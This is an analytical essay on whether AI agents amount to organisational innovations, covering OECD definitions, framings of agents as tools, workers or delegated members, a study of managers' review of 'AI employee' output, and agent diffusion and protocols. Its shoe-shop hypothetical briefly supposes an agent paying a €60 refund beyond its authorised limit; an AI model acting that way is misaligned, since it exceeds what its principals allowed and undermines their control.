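A program that sorts a company's incoming mail may work so smoothly that nobody notices it. If it replaced fixed filters, nobody's work has changed and it is at most a process innovation. It may not even be that if it arrived in a routine update, because the OECD excludes minor updates to existing software. But if a clerk used to read the mail and decide what was urgent, the program has taken over a decision that affects other people, including customers whose complaints it may delay. That makes it an organisational innovation under premise 1, though a small one. Whether anyone notices the program has little bearing on this classification, so Serenko and Detlor's low rating for background agents is a poor guide here.

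An employee who uses an agent without the firm's knowledge is harder to classify. Suppose an analyst has an agent write the monthly sales report and tells nobody. The 2005 definition excludes this because management has made no decision. The 2018 definition probably does too, since it is hard to see how a firm can bring a process into use without knowing about it. The analyst now does their own work differently, and may have left to the agent judgements that the firm was paying them to make, but everyone else's duties are the same as before. This seems to be a personal innovation rather than an organisational one.

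If 40 of the department's 50 analysts do the same, that description is less convincing. The managers are now wrong about who writes most of the reports, and a checking procedure designed for human mistakes may miss the agents' mistakes. Whether the organisation has changed depends on whether it is defined by its official rules, which are the same as before, or by what people actually do, which has changed a great deal. The OECD's 2005 condition fits the first definition. That is sensible for a questionnaire, because managers cannot report what they don't know, but it is a serious limitation for research on agents, because it excludes changes like this one. If the managers find out and set rules on which reports an agent may write and who checks them, the organisation has changed under both definitions, because the official division of work is different too.

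The clearest case is an agent that takes over a department's queue. In a hypothetical insurance office, staff used to assess every claim. Now an agent pays small claims, drafts decisions on medium-sized ones and passes the rest to staff, some of whom also audit a sample of the claims it has paid. The right to approve small claims has moved from staff to the agent. Strictly, the 2005 wording covers decisions distributed "among employees", so this transfer qualifies only if the program counts as a kind of worker. The new auditing duties qualify in any case. If management planned all these changes, the office has both a process innovation and an organisational one.

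Whether an agent counts as an organisational innovation depends partly on what it replaced. If older software already paid small claims by a fixed formula, the agent has replaced another program and hardly anyone's authority has changed. It also depends on how people use their authority. Suppose the office requires a clerk to approve each of the agent's decisions. The clerk still decides formally, but if the clerk approves 998 out of 1,000 decisions after looking at each for four seconds, most of the authority has moved to the agent in practice. The short review time is better evidence of this than the approval rate, because a careful clerk would also approve nearly everything from a very accurate agent.

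A start-up designed around agents from its first day has no earlier arrangement to change. Read literally, premise 1 excludes it, although it may use agents more thoroughly than any established firm. The 2005 definition includes too much, since everything a new firm does is new to that firm. In 2018 the OECD dealt with this by comparing a new firm's processes with those of its competitors. It added that statisticians may need to report start-ups separately, because their managers may regard everything they do as an innovation.

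Under the 2018 rule, a two-person accounting firm whose agents prepare all the accounts is innovative if its rivals employ bookkeepers to do it, but a firm founded on the same plan five years later, when most of its rivals work that way, is not. That seems right, but premise 1 should then be reworded to say that adopting the innovation means arranging work and authority differently from before or, for a new organisation, differently from comparable organisations.

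### E-mail, spreadsheets and matters of degree

The most damaging objection to the argument is that e-mail and spreadsheets would pass the same test. E-mail let junior employees write to a director without going through a secretary, and managers began typing their own messages instead of giving them to typists. Spreadsheets let managers redo budgets that they had previously sent back to an accounts clerk or the computing department. Both technologies changed who did what, and they probably had some effect on who made decisions, because they changed who had the information. If the label fits these too, calling agents organisational innovations seems to mean little more than that people use them at work.

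A defender of the label can accept all this and reply that innovations are organisational to different degrees, and that the degree is worth measuring, just as lenders measure risk even though every loan carries some. On this view, e-mail and spreadsheets were organisational innovations, more so in some firms than in others, and it is useful to ask how much an agent has changed the division of work and authority.

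Organisations can leave decisions to a spreadsheet as well as to an agent. A bank does so when it rejects every applicant whose score falls below the number in a certain cell. The bank's staff wrote that rule and can read it, whereas a language-model agent can deal with cases for which nobody wrote a rule. That difference is important, but it is also one of degree, because agents vary a lot in how much freedom they have.

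To measure the degree, a researcher would need records from before and after adoption. Useful measures would include:

- the share of cases in which a different person or program now does the work;
- the share of decisions that take effect without approval from whoever used to make them, by number and by value;
- the number of people, other than the agent's users, whose duties have changed;
- the approval rules, job descriptions and contracts that the organisation has rewritten;
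- the time and cost of going back to the old arrangement.

These measures can give very different answers about the same agent. Suppose the insurance office receives 1,000 claims a week. The agent pays 600 small claims, averaging €100, without staff approval. It drafts decisions on another 300 for staff, and the remaining 100 go straight to staff. The 400 claims that staff decide average €2,000. The agent therefore makes the first assessment of 90% of claims and the final decision on 60%. But the claims it decides are worth €60,000 out of a weekly total of €860,000, so it controls only 7% of the money.

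No formula combines these figures into a single score. A regulator might care most about the value of the decisions, while staff might care more about whose duties have changed. How to weight the figures is a matter of judgement, as is whether a difference is "significant" under the OECD's definition, but keeping them separate lets people see what they disagree about.

On these measures, e-mail would probably score high for the number of people whose duties changed and close to zero for decisions that take effect without approval. An agent that pays claims could score high on both. An agent that only drafts text for its user might score lower than e-mail, and people who favour calling agents organisational innovations should accept that result. The spreadsheet was very likely a bigger organisational innovation than a coding agent that one programmer tries for an afternoon.

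The reply answers the objection, but it means that "agents are organisational innovations" is no longer an interesting general truth. It has to become a set of claims about particular uses, which need data that researchers seldom have. Castellacci reviewed 44 recent studies of AI in firms and found that only four recorded what the AI was for. A study would need much more detail than that to show who had gained or lost the right to decide.

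### Needing a reorganisation and being one

A technology is not an organisational innovation just because it requires organisational change, in the same way that a hospital scanner is not an innovation in building just because it needs a reinforced floor. Even if agents pay off only when firms reorganise around them, as people sometimes argue in defence of the label, that does not make the agents themselves organisational innovations.

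Plant and Murrell (1997) made an early version of the claim about needs in *The Agile Organization*. They described purchasing systems in which agents would collect product information over a network, while other programs compared suppliers' quotes with the firm's requirements and each supplier's history. They called AI an enabling technology for "agile" organisations, which can produce customised goods quickly and in small batches, but thought it suited only mature organisations that had already streamlined their processes. In their account, the flexible firm is the organisational innovation, and agents are one means of creating it.

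Castellacci gives a more recent example of a technology that needs organisational change but is not necessarily an organisational change itself. He imagines a municipal administration that gives its staff a commercial AI assistant for routine letters and meeting minutes. The software is easy to buy, but getting staff to change how they draft is difficult. Yet the same officials can still approve and sign the same letters.

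He also describes how the consulting firm KPMG applied an assistant from the software company SAP to its own records of past software migrations. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. Much of the work was choosing which documents to give the assistant. That took organisational effort, but consultants could benefit without anyone gaining or losing the right to make decisions.

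An organisational innovation can also bring benefits without further reorganisation. For example, a shopkeeper who lets an agent grant refunds of up to €20, instead of approving each one personally, transfers a small amount of authority. This saves the shopkeeper time immediately, and nothing else in the shop has to change.

Imagining the agent without the change in how people work is one way to tell the two claims apart. If KPMG's consultants had kept all their old habits, the firm would still have had its assistant, though a less useful one. The insurance office would have had a software licence but no shorter queue if it had never let its agent pay claims or draft decisions.

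The claims also need different evidence. Higher productivity in firms that reorganise would support the claim that firms must reorganise to benefit from agents, but it would not show that adopting agents is itself a reorganisation. To show that, a researcher has to compare who did the work and who could approve it before and after adoption. The OECD can count a change as an innovation even if it fails or brings no benefit. If the insurer's agent paid too many claims and profits fell, the right to approve those claims would still have moved.

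## Agents described as tools, workers or members of an organisation

Under the OECD's 2005 wording, moving a decision from staff to a program is an organisational innovation only if the program counts as a kind of worker. Companies and researchers disagree about whether it does. Some describe an agent as a tool that its owner sets up, others as a worker with a role and a manager, and others as a member of the organisation with delegated rights and duties. Some sociologists think software becomes an agent only when people treat it as one.

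A hypothetical online shoe shop makes these descriptions easier to compare. The shop's agent reads refund requests, looks up the orders and pays refunds of up to €50 without human approval. For larger sums, it writes a recommendation and a clerk decides. One Friday, the shop introduces an ambiguously worded returns policy. By Monday, the agent has paid 200 customers €40 each, or €8,000 in total, for worn shoes that the shop never meant to take back.

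### The agent as a tool

On the tool view, the agent is software that the shop bought and configured, like its accounting package. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), which measures delegation using agent configurations shared on GitHub, gives as a reason that current agents have no independent goals, so their behaviour depends on the goal, procedure and resources that a user specifies. On this view, the shop lost €8,000 because someone wrote a bad instruction, and it should correct the instruction.

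The strongest argument for describing agents as tools is that it keeps attention on the people in charge. Brookings, an American think tank, warns that human-like language in policy can blur responsibility, because it suggests that AI systems act independently of whoever designs, configures and deploys them. *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (2026), an essay republished by the research society ISPR, calls the word “employee” a branding exercise that is convenient when something goes wrong.

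The essay also describes a Stanford project that told 1,500 workers in 104 jobs what AI could do in their work and asked what would help. Law clerks thought AI could help them keep cases moving. But workers often rejected the tasks that technology experts considered most suitable for AI, such as checking customers' credit ratings for sales representatives. People who think of agents as tools would expect this, since a tool has to suit the worker's own understanding of the job.

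The tool view is weakest in assuming that the user specifies what the agent does. Older automated systems had a fixed set of possible actions, but, as *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out, today's agents interpret vague instructions and so have more discretion. Nobody at the shop specified what to do about worn shoes. A defender could reasonably reply that the shop is still responsible for what the agent did, because it chose software that fills such gaps. The tool view therefore helps identify who is responsible afterwards, but it is not much help in predicting what the agent will do.

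### The agent as a worker

Many who call agents workers sell or use them. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, mention the bank BNY Mellon, which reports having "digital employees" on its payments team, and Amazon, which describes its customer-service agents as "intelligent teammates". An executive at a logistics company told them that its agent had a job description and performance targets. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, describes an extreme and partly joking example, HurumoAI, whose only product is an app that promises to automate procrastination. The journalist Evan Ratliff is the company's only human, and his two co-founders are bots.

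There is a more serious case for describing agents as employees. Wiles and colleagues define an AI employee as an agent to which an organisation has given a standing role, for example with access to data, a set of tasks or some authority to act. The technology is often the same as in an agent that one person operates. They imagine an AI employee in a finance department with a job title, monthly performance reviews and its own inbox. It matches invoices to purchase orders and can schedule routine invoices for payment, but a manager must approve the payments before any money leaves the firm. Colleagues can send it an invoice without learning how to prompt a language model. The shoe shop also needed someone to handle refunds before it had an agent, and a job description can naturally record what the agent may do and who oversees it.

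Describing AI as a colleague is already fairly common in some departments. Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisation chart or a similar chart of who does what. Listing agents was most common in large firms and in technology and finance. The researchers recruited the managers through a professional expert network, so the percentages may not hold for employers in general.

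Wiles and colleagues tested whether describing AI as a tool or an employee changes how managers behave. They gave managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors, and 813 managers provided usable results. One group read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. Another read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third read that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee. Over the whole sample, the labels made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes.

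They did make a difference among managers whose organisations already listed agents on a chart.

| Managers in organisations with agents on a chart | Told "AI tool" | Change when told "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of review (0 to 100) | 44 | About 7 points lower |
| Asked for another review when it could cost them money | 50% | About 22 points higher |
| Share of responsibility they gave themselves | 51% | About 9 points lower |
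| Share of responsibility they gave the AI system | 19% | About 8 points higher |

The accuracy score combines how many errors a manager caught with how many of the flagged passages were errors. The score did not fall in the same way when managers thought they were checking a human employee's work. This fits poorly with the worker view, which implies that managers will supervise an agent roughly as they supervise staff. These managers do not seem to have treated ALEX-3 as either a tool or a colleague.

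The researchers publicly registered their plan, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026), in January 2026. It included error detection and escalation, so they probably did not choose these outcomes to suit the data. But the result still needs some caution. If 23% of the final sample worked in organisations with agents on a chart, the finding rests on fewer than 200 people, or about 60 for each label. The researchers also could not assign managers to such organisations at random. They found that company size, industry and managers' own use of AI did not explain the pattern, but some other difference might.

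Besides the label, the descriptions also differed in how long the agent had been in use. Finance managers in the tool group read that they had "recently started using" the tool, while ALEX-3 was described as having been on the team for six months. Some managers may have checked ALEX-3's work less carefully because they assumed it had proved reliable. However, the human Alex had also been there for six months, and that did not make managers less accurate.

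The March 2026 draft of the research supports the claim that calling an AI agent an "employee" can weaken checking of its work where an organisation has already made that label official. Elsewhere, the label seems to do little harm or good. Popular accounts of the research make broader claims. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that managers review an AI's work less carefully as soon as they start thinking of it as a coworker.

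### The agent as a member with delegated authority

Other researchers focus more on who has which rights and duties than on job titles. In *The Next Generation of Research on IS Use*, Baird and Maruping (2021) criticised research on information systems for treating software as a passive tool. They argued that newer "agentic" systems are not always subordinate to their users and can take on responsibility for tasks with ambiguous requirements. They therefore proposed that researchers study delegation instead of use.

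In this framework, the person and the software each have abilities and resources, preferences, and a role. Delegating involves appraising whether to hand over a task, distributing the rights and responsibilities, and coordinating the work afterwards. Either can delegate to the other. For example, the shoe shop delegates small refunds to its agent, and the agent passes large ones to a clerk.

Later work has divided delegation into parts. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) judged separately how much work an AI should do, how closely people should stay involved, how far the AI should lead, and who should make the important decisions. A customer-service manager could, without contradiction, want the agent to do nearly all the work on large refunds but have no say in the outcome.

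*Reinterpreting agency theory in the era of artificial intelligence* introduces the term "delegation fidelity" for users' sense of whether an AI kept to the goals, limits and permissions they authorised, regardless of whether the result was good. The shop's agent may have been faithful when it refunded the worn shoes, since each refund was under €50 and a plausible reading of the policy allowed it. If it had paid a justified €60 refund without asking, the customer would have received the right amount, but the agent would have exceeded its authority. The theory predicts that managers will object to the €60 refund too, although someone who judged the agent only by its output, as a tool, would have no reason to object.

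Some evidence suggests that people divide decisions with agents in a regular way. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Zoe Hitzig and colleagues analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished. The agent made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. When the agent also made most of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per instruction, compared with about eight when the user kept control of execution.

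Over the same period, people handed over a wider range of work. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis doubled to about 20%. These figures come from the agent's maker, which used a language model to read the sessions and judge who made each decision, so the exact percentages are uncertain. They also exclude agents that run without a person in the conversation, such as the shop's refund agent.

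Delegation theory is easier to apply to an agent's rights than to its duties. If an agent has the right to pay €50, the payment goes through, but a duty usually requires someone who can enforce it. Wiles and colleagues note that an organisation can train, sanction or reassign a person, but has no comparable way to hold an AI system accountable, even one with a name and targets. They call the gap between who seems responsible and who can be held responsible an "accountability wedge". One manager told them that nobody would give the AI a low performance review, but that a mistake was "not on you as a human" either. Nobody inside the firm then answers for the mistake, regardless of who is legally liable.

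### Agency as something people attribute

Some sociologists avoid the question of what an agent is and study how people come to treat something as one. Actor-network theory, which the French sociologist Bruno Latour helped to develop, is part of the background to this approach. Latour called anything that makes a difference to a situation an actor, including an automatic door closer. *Artificial Intelligence and Social Action* (Schrape, 2025) explains that the door closer replaced the porters who used to shut the doors of public buildings, and made new demands on visitors, who had to get through in time.

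In the 1990s, researchers began applying this theory to software agents. *Intelligent agency* (1998) examined the promise of a "digital butler" that would act for its owner online. It argued that agency always depends on bodies and settings, so it makes little sense to separate people from their technology. Rieder wrote *Agent Technology and the Delegation-Paradigm in a Networked Society* when shopping bots were still fairly new. He thought people were moving from operating computers directly to delegating to them, and that autonomous agents deserved study as "social actors" as well as programs.

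Latour's definition is too broad for the shoe shop, because under it, both the agent and the web form on which customers complain are actors. Schrape considers such broad attribution only partly useful, and builds on earlier German work to distinguish five levels of agency. At the first level, a thing has an effect, as a door closer does. At the second, it also selects between alternatives, as a program that pays refunds by a fixed rule does. At the third, it can devise a new alternative. The shop's agent may be able to do this, for example by offering half the money back and a free repair. The fourth and fifth levels are acting intentionally and applying experience from one part of life to another. In March 2025 Schrape thought that publicly known AI systems were still limited at the top two levels. AI has changed a great deal since then, but the scale can still be used to compare systems.

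Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski (2024), in *The Matrix of AI Agency*, move further from the idea of agency as a property by describing it as a social status, a licence to act that other people grant. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, take up this argument and use a distinction from linguistic anthropology between flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the ability to control and plan one's behaviour and anticipate how others will react. Accountability means that others praise or blame an agent, recognise its right to act, and expect it to meet obligations. They compared six well-known definitions of an agent from the mid-1990s. All six included control, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included any element of accountability.

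By this standard, the refund agent is flexible and has a recognised right to pay €50. Whether it has obligations depends on the staff. If they ask it to explain its refunds and treat its answers as an account of what happened, they give it some of the status of a colleague. Timaite and Castelle doubt that this makes sense with present systems, partly because a model's later explanations may have little to do with how it produced the output. They also warn of "agency washing", where companies use an AI's supposed agency to escape blame for their own products. This warning is similar to the case for treating agents as tools, although Timaite and Castelle start from a very different position.

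In 2000, the information-systems researcher Wanda Orlikowski made a related argument about ordinary office software. She argued that a technology has no fixed organisational structure built into it, and that structure emerges as people use the technology repeatedly. She had studied Lotus Notes, in which SwiftFile later filed e-mail, and found that some consultants hardly used its features for sharing knowledge, while support staff at a software company organised their handling of customers' problems around it. Wiles and colleagues cite her to explain why the word "employee" might matter only in organisations that have built agents into their routines.

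If the shoe shop's clerks recheck every small refund before the money goes out, the agent is a drafting aid, whatever its official limit. If they approve its large refunds unread, like the insurance clerk who spent four seconds on each decision, they keep what economists call formal authority and leave real authority to the agent. The software's settings are the same in both cases, so only observing the clerks would reveal either habit.

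A weakness of the attribution view is that people can be wrong. Everyone at the shop may blame the agent for the loss on the worn shoes, even though rewriting one sentence of the policy would have been the easiest way to prevent it. Knowing how staff assign blame helps explain how they will behave, but it does not show whom they should have blamed.

### Training, supervision, blame and dismissal

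After the €8,000 weekend, the shop's managers would do different things depending on which description they accepted.

| | Tool | Worker | Member | Attributed agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Change the settings and teach staff to use them | Brief the agent and correct it, like a new clerk | State its authority and when it must ask | Find out whom staff expect to learn |
| Supervision | Test the software and read its logs | Have a manager review its performance | Check that it kept within its authority | Watch who really checks its work |
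| Blame | Whoever chose or configured it | The agent, perhaps with its manager | Whoever set its limits, unless it broke them | Whoever colleagues ask for an explanation |
| Dismissal | Switch it off or cancel the licence | Put another agent or a person in the role | Withdraw some or all of its authority | Stop accepting its decisions as valid |

Anthropic's data on user expertise fit descriptions of agents as both tools and workers. Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice at the task ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or better. A tool also works better for a skilled operator, but the skill that mattered here was understanding the problem, not writing code, and a manager who understands the problem also gets better work from staff. In sessions that produced code, people in management jobs had a slightly higher rate of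 verified success than software engineers. Anthropic suggests that managing people may be good practice for directing agents, though managers may simply be more likely to say so when they get what they wanted.

Correcting an agent differs from training a clerk, who will probably remember hearing about the worn shoes. Timaite and Castelle observed in 2025 that models could not learn continually, so praising or blaming one would make no difference. The shop can add a correction to the agent's instructions, and the agent will then behave as if it had learned, but this is more like changing a setting than coaching.

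The tool view has a practical advantage for supervision because it suggests testing the agent on past cases. Before the new policy took effect, the shop could have run last year's refund requests through the agent and looked for surprising payments, which it could not do with a clerk. Someone who thought of the agent mainly as a junior colleague might not think of this test, and would wait for the monthly review. Delegation theory would lead the managers to examine different cases, especially those near the €50 limit and those where the agent should have asked for help, and the shop could easily do both checks.

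The choice of description seems most likely to cause harm when people assign blame. In research by Wiles and colleagues, a manager whose organisation had named its agent Kevin said the usual reaction to an error was "Kevin made a mistake." At the shop, this reaction would direct attention away from whoever wrote the ambiguous policy. The tool view avoids that, but it can be unfair to the person who set up the agent if nobody could reasonably have foreseen how it would interpret the new wording. On the member view, the managers would ask whether the agent had exceeded its limits. It had not, so the fault would lie with the limits and with whoever approved them.

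The comparison with a worker is weakest on dismissal. A clerk may take more care because losing the job would hurt, but the threat of dismissal gives the shop no such influence over its agent. If the shop cancels the agent's licence, the same model will go on working for other shops. The shop can, however, reduce the agent's limit to €10 on Monday and restore it on Friday, which would be odd with a clerk and is more like suspending a permit than firing someone. Timaite and Castelle give a real example from California, which has both granted and revoked permission for driverless cars to operate.

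### Which descriptions fit an organisational innovation

On the tool view, the shop has bought a program, and any reorganisation is a separate event. This conflicts with the general claim that agents are organisational innovations, but not with the weaker claim that some *uses* of agents are. A manager can regard the refund agent as a tool and still recognise that clerks no longer decide small refunds. *Who Delegates to AI?* combines the two ideas, treating a configuration both as settings that control the software and as evidence that someone has committed part of their work to it.

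Describing agents as workers partly supports the general claim that they are organisational innovations. If an agent is a kind of employee, giving it the power to pay refunds fits the OECD's 2005 wording. Taken literally, though, the description can also imply that no organisational change has occurred. A shop that replaces one refund clerk with another has not reorganised. On this view, the same is true if an agent takes over the clerk's role with the same limits and the same manager.

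Delegation theory fits best because, like the definition of an organisational innovation, it describes a change in who does what and who may decide. It adds little support for the same reason, since saying that the shop has delegated authority to its agent only restates the claim that the agent is an organisational innovation. Baird and Maruping's framework also centres on one person and one system, so it must be extended to cover a department.

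The attribution view conflicts only with the idea that the innovation is in the software. It helps to explain why the same agent could reorganise one firm and leave another unchanged. It also suggests how an organisation could change without anyone planning it. Adding the refund agent to the shop's organisation chart does not change who may pay refunds. But if Wiles and colleagues are right, once such listings are established, managers may begin to check the agent's work less carefully and pass more of it to their own colleagues for review. Those colleagues' duties would then change, although the managers had only decided to redraw a chart.

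## How agent software spreads from one organisation to another

Firms seldom decide entirely on their own to adopt agent software. They hear about it from suppliers, watch what competitors do, and sometimes adopt it because a large customer pressures them to. In *Technology Diffusion*, McKean, Shorter and colleagues (2007; journal version 2008) examined these influences to find out why so few companies used agents after more than a decade of publicity.

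Their work was part of AgentLink III, a project that supported agent research with European public money. They had in mind adopters that develop software, either for themselves or for clients. This group is narrower than the firms that now buy finished agents, but most of the reasons for delay apply to both.

### Why firms do not all adopt at once

Organisations have to know about a technology before they can adopt it. In the 1990s few people in the wider software industry knew much about agents, so AgentLink sent e-mail alerts and a newsletter and held an annual conference for industry.

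Firms that have heard of agents still differ in how much they need them. Physicists and weather forecasters bought supercomputers long before car designers did, because they needed them more. Early users of agents included logistics companies, which wanted to replan deliveries when something went wrong, and defence organisations, which wanted realistic simulations for training. A success in one of these industries was probably weak evidence that agents would help a firm in the other.

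Cost and risk give firms a reason to wait even when they want the technology. Prices usually fall as more customers and suppliers enter the market. Suppliers fix bugs, and other companies produce tools that make the technology easier to use. Telecom Italia and BT both supported toolkits for building agents, yet telephone companies rarely put agents on their main networks because they thought it too risky. Waiting can be sensible for each company but still slow adoption overall, because prices fall and tools improve only if some companies buy the technology.

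Some technologies are network goods, which become more valuable to each user as others adopt them. A fax machine is useless to a company if no one else has one. Similarly, an agent that negotiates with suppliers' agents is useless until the suppliers have agents too.

Firms also pressure each other to adopt technology. General Electric made most of its suppliers, including law firms, bid for its business in online auctions. A supplier that gave in could be acting rationally, because an important customer's demand can reduce the risk of adopting.

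Imitation is harder to assess. McKean and colleagues accept that firms adopt technology out of fashion, and they count the wish to have the latest technology as a need like any other. This is reasonable in a model that predicts what firms will do, but it makes need impossible to disprove as an explanation, because any firm that adopted agents must by this definition have needed them.

### Agents within one firm and between several

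Network effects matter much less for an agent that works inside a single company. SCA Packaging, which makes cardboard boxes, used an agent-based simulation of one of its factories to find ways of holding less stock. It cut its warehouse levels by more than 35% and still met its delivery commitments, without needing any other company to adopt the software.

Acklin, a Dutch firm, built the KIR system so that agents could exchange information between three insurers in Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany. European rules gave insurers three months to settle claims for car accidents abroad, but each company stored its data differently, and staff exchanged information by phone, fax and e-mail. In KIR, agents represented each insurer's data sources and released only the items that the requesting agent had permission to see. Some agents were available only during office hours because their databases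 were too.

According to McKean and colleagues, the time needed to identify a client and claim fell from six months to two minutes, most of which was delay in the e-mail system that carried the agents' messages. One insurer needed three fewer people for the work. The staff reduction is a better guide to the labour saved, since a claim that took six months to identify had probably spent nearly all that time waiting. KIR also changed how insurers shared information, because an agent now applied the rules on what one insurer could learn from another.

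Three insurers can agree among themselves on how their agents will communicate, since there are only three pairs of companies to connect. With 50 insurers there are 1,225 pairs, which is why agent researchers put so much effort into standards. Standards let two systems work together even if their owners have never met.

### Object-oriented programming as a precedent

McKean and colleagues looked at object-oriented programming to judge how long agents might take to spread. This kind of programming builds software out of units that combine data with the operations on it. Ole-Johan Dahl and Kristen Nygaard invented the first object-oriented language, Simula, in 1962. The term "object-orientation" dates from 1970. The first textbook on the language C++ appeared in 1985, and the official American standard for C++ followed in 1998.

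The paper gives the time from the first language to that standard as 32 years, but its own dates make it 36. The figure seems to come from an earlier version, *The AgentLink III Technology Diffusion Model* (McKean, Shorter and colleagues, 2005), where it referred to the time until the public release of another language, Java. By either count, the technique took more than three decades to mature, and in that time it gained conferences, journals, tools and trained programmers.

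They expected agents to have a harder time spreading than object orientation had. By 2007, anything new had to work with far more existing software, and many more companies had an interest in keeping things as they were. They also thought software had improved so much that the next improvement would bring smaller gains. They concluded that no technology in the near future was likely to have anything like the impact of object orientation.

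The precedent has been a poor guide to how fast language-model agents would spread. Their main protocols appeared in November 2024 and April 2025, and by the autumn of 2026 they had a foundation, several conferences and support from the largest cloud companies. The agents had the advantage of reusing the web's established methods for sending messages and checking passwords, and a language model supplied much of the ability that programmers once had to build by hand. A technology still seems to need a supporting industry, but this time most of that industry already existed.

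### A simulation of 50 firms

McKean and colleagues built a simulation to explore how standards and business relationships affect how quickly firms adopt agents. Each of its 50 firms is at one of five stages: not yet considering agents, considering them, trying them, partly adopted or fully adopted. In each round, which the paper calls a generation, a firm can move forward one stage, stay where it is or go back one. Firms that have fully adopted agents never go back.

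Seven factors, each between 0 and 1, affect a firm's decision. The firm's need is a random number that stays the same. Cost starts high and falls along an S-shaped curve as more firms adopt, while the availability of tools rises along another. The fourth factor is 1 if a standard exists and 0 if none does, and the fifth is a random number for the discouraging effect of having two standards. The result of a trial is also random. Influence is the average stage reached by the firms with power over this one.

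The weight of each factor depends on the firm's current stage:

| Factor | Not considered | Considering | Trying | Partly adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cost | −1 | −3 | −3 | −5 |
| Tools | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| A standard exists | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Competing standards | −1 | −4 | −2 | −3 |
| Trial result | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Influence of other firms | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose a firm has not yet considered agents. Its need is 0.6, the cost is 0.8, tools are at 0.1, influence is at 0.2 and there is no standard. The weighted sum is (5 × 0.6) − (1 × 0.8) + (1 × 0.1) + (5 × 0.2) = 3.3. The paper scales the weights to keep the result between −1 and 1 but does not explain how. Assuming the sum is divided by the total of the weights' absolute values, which is 14 at this stage, the firm has a 24% chance of moving forward. A single standard adds 1 to the sum and raises the chance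 to 31%. If the result were negative, its size would be the chance of moving back.

A standard makes much more difference once the firm is considering agents. With the same values and the same assumption, its chance of starting a trial is about 6% without a standard and 22.5% with one. If nothing else changed, it would spend an average of 17 generations thinking about agents in the first case and between four and five in the second. (These examples leave out a separate random draw for whether the firm can afford the technology.)

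McKean and colleagues arranged the firms in five kinds of network. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each network with no standard, one standard and two, and recorded how many generations passed before all 50 firms had fully adopted agents. The averages were:

| Network | No standard | One standard | Two standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconnected firms | 66.9 | 26.5 | 48.4 |
| Many connections between firms | 66.7 | 26.8 | 48.7 |
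| Shallow supply chains: five leading firms, each directly influencing nine others | 25.0 | 17.6 | 22.1 |
| Deep supply chains: five leading firms, each with nine others in a line | 76.5 | 26.6 | 49.1 |
| Deep supply chains that overlap | 67.6 | 19.8 | 48.7 |

A single standard cut the time to full adoption by more than half in every network except shallow supply chains, where it saved about 30%. Even without a standard, these chains reached full adoption slightly sooner than unconnected firms did with one, which suggests that a few powerful customers like General Electric could speed adoption as much as a standards committee. Having many connections made almost no difference by itself. This is surprising, because influence has a weight of 5 at every stage, but the paper doesn't discuss it.

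The finding that two standards are better than none but worse than one follows from the model's weights, so it is less informative than it looks. McKean and colleagues do not state whether the fourth factor is 1 or 0 when there are two standards. If it were 0, competing standards could only slow firms down, and two would be worse than none, which contradicts the results. If it is 1, the ranking is guaranteed, because one standard adds 4 to the sum for a firm that is considering agents, and two add between 0 and 4. They had good reasons to weight two standards this way, because rival standards can make firms postpone a decision but also bring more publicity.

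They did not calibrate the model against real adoption decisions. They chose the weights from the marketing literature and their own case studies, and set the cost curve by trial and error. A generation doesn't correspond to any particular length of time. They warned against using the results to guide marketing or industrial policy, and defended the exercise as a way to sharpen intuition. That defence seems fair for the effect of powerful customers, which is not obvious from the weights. Time to full adoption is also a slightly odd measure, because it depends on the most reluctant firm and gives little indication of when most firms adopted.

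### From FIPA to Agent2Agent

In 2007, several organisations were developing overlapping standards for agents. One of the most important, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), defined a language for messages between agents. Each message had a type, such as asking or telling, that showed its purpose.

Nwana and Ndumu, two BT researchers who took part in FIPA, doubted that this would be enough. In *A Perspective on Software Agents Research*, they imagined a personal agent that arranges a trip from a town near London to the east coast of the United States. It has to find the companies that sell flights and rooms, send them messages they can read, and connect to booking systems that are much older than agents. It also needs to share their concepts. "First leg" has a clear meaning in travel, but an agent that doesn't know the conversation is about a trip could easily misread it.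 Nwana and Ndumu thought researchers had badly neglected the problem of shared concepts. They also called FIPA's language vague and asked how anyone could test whether a product complied with it.

Of today's two best-known protocols, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, such as a company's booking system, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects it to other agents.

| | MCP | A2A |
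|---|---|---|
| Introduced by | Anthropic, November 2024 | Google, April 2025 |
| Joined the Linux Foundation | December 2025 | June 2025 |
| Main change in 2026 | July version, which broke with earlier ones | First stable version, 1.0, in March |

*Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) describes how one agent makes a request of another. An agent publishes an "Agent Card", a file that lists what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. A second agent reads the card, sends a request and gets back either an answer or a task, which it can follow until the task succeeds or fails. The task can also pause until someone supplies more information, which allows a person to approve the next step.

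A2A solves much of the communication problem in the travel example. Finding agents is still difficult because the standard does not define a common directory, although a program that knows a company's web address can look up its card there. The problem of shared concepts has probably become easier because cards describe skills and give example requests in ordinary language, and a language model can usually work out what "first leg" means from the rest of a message.

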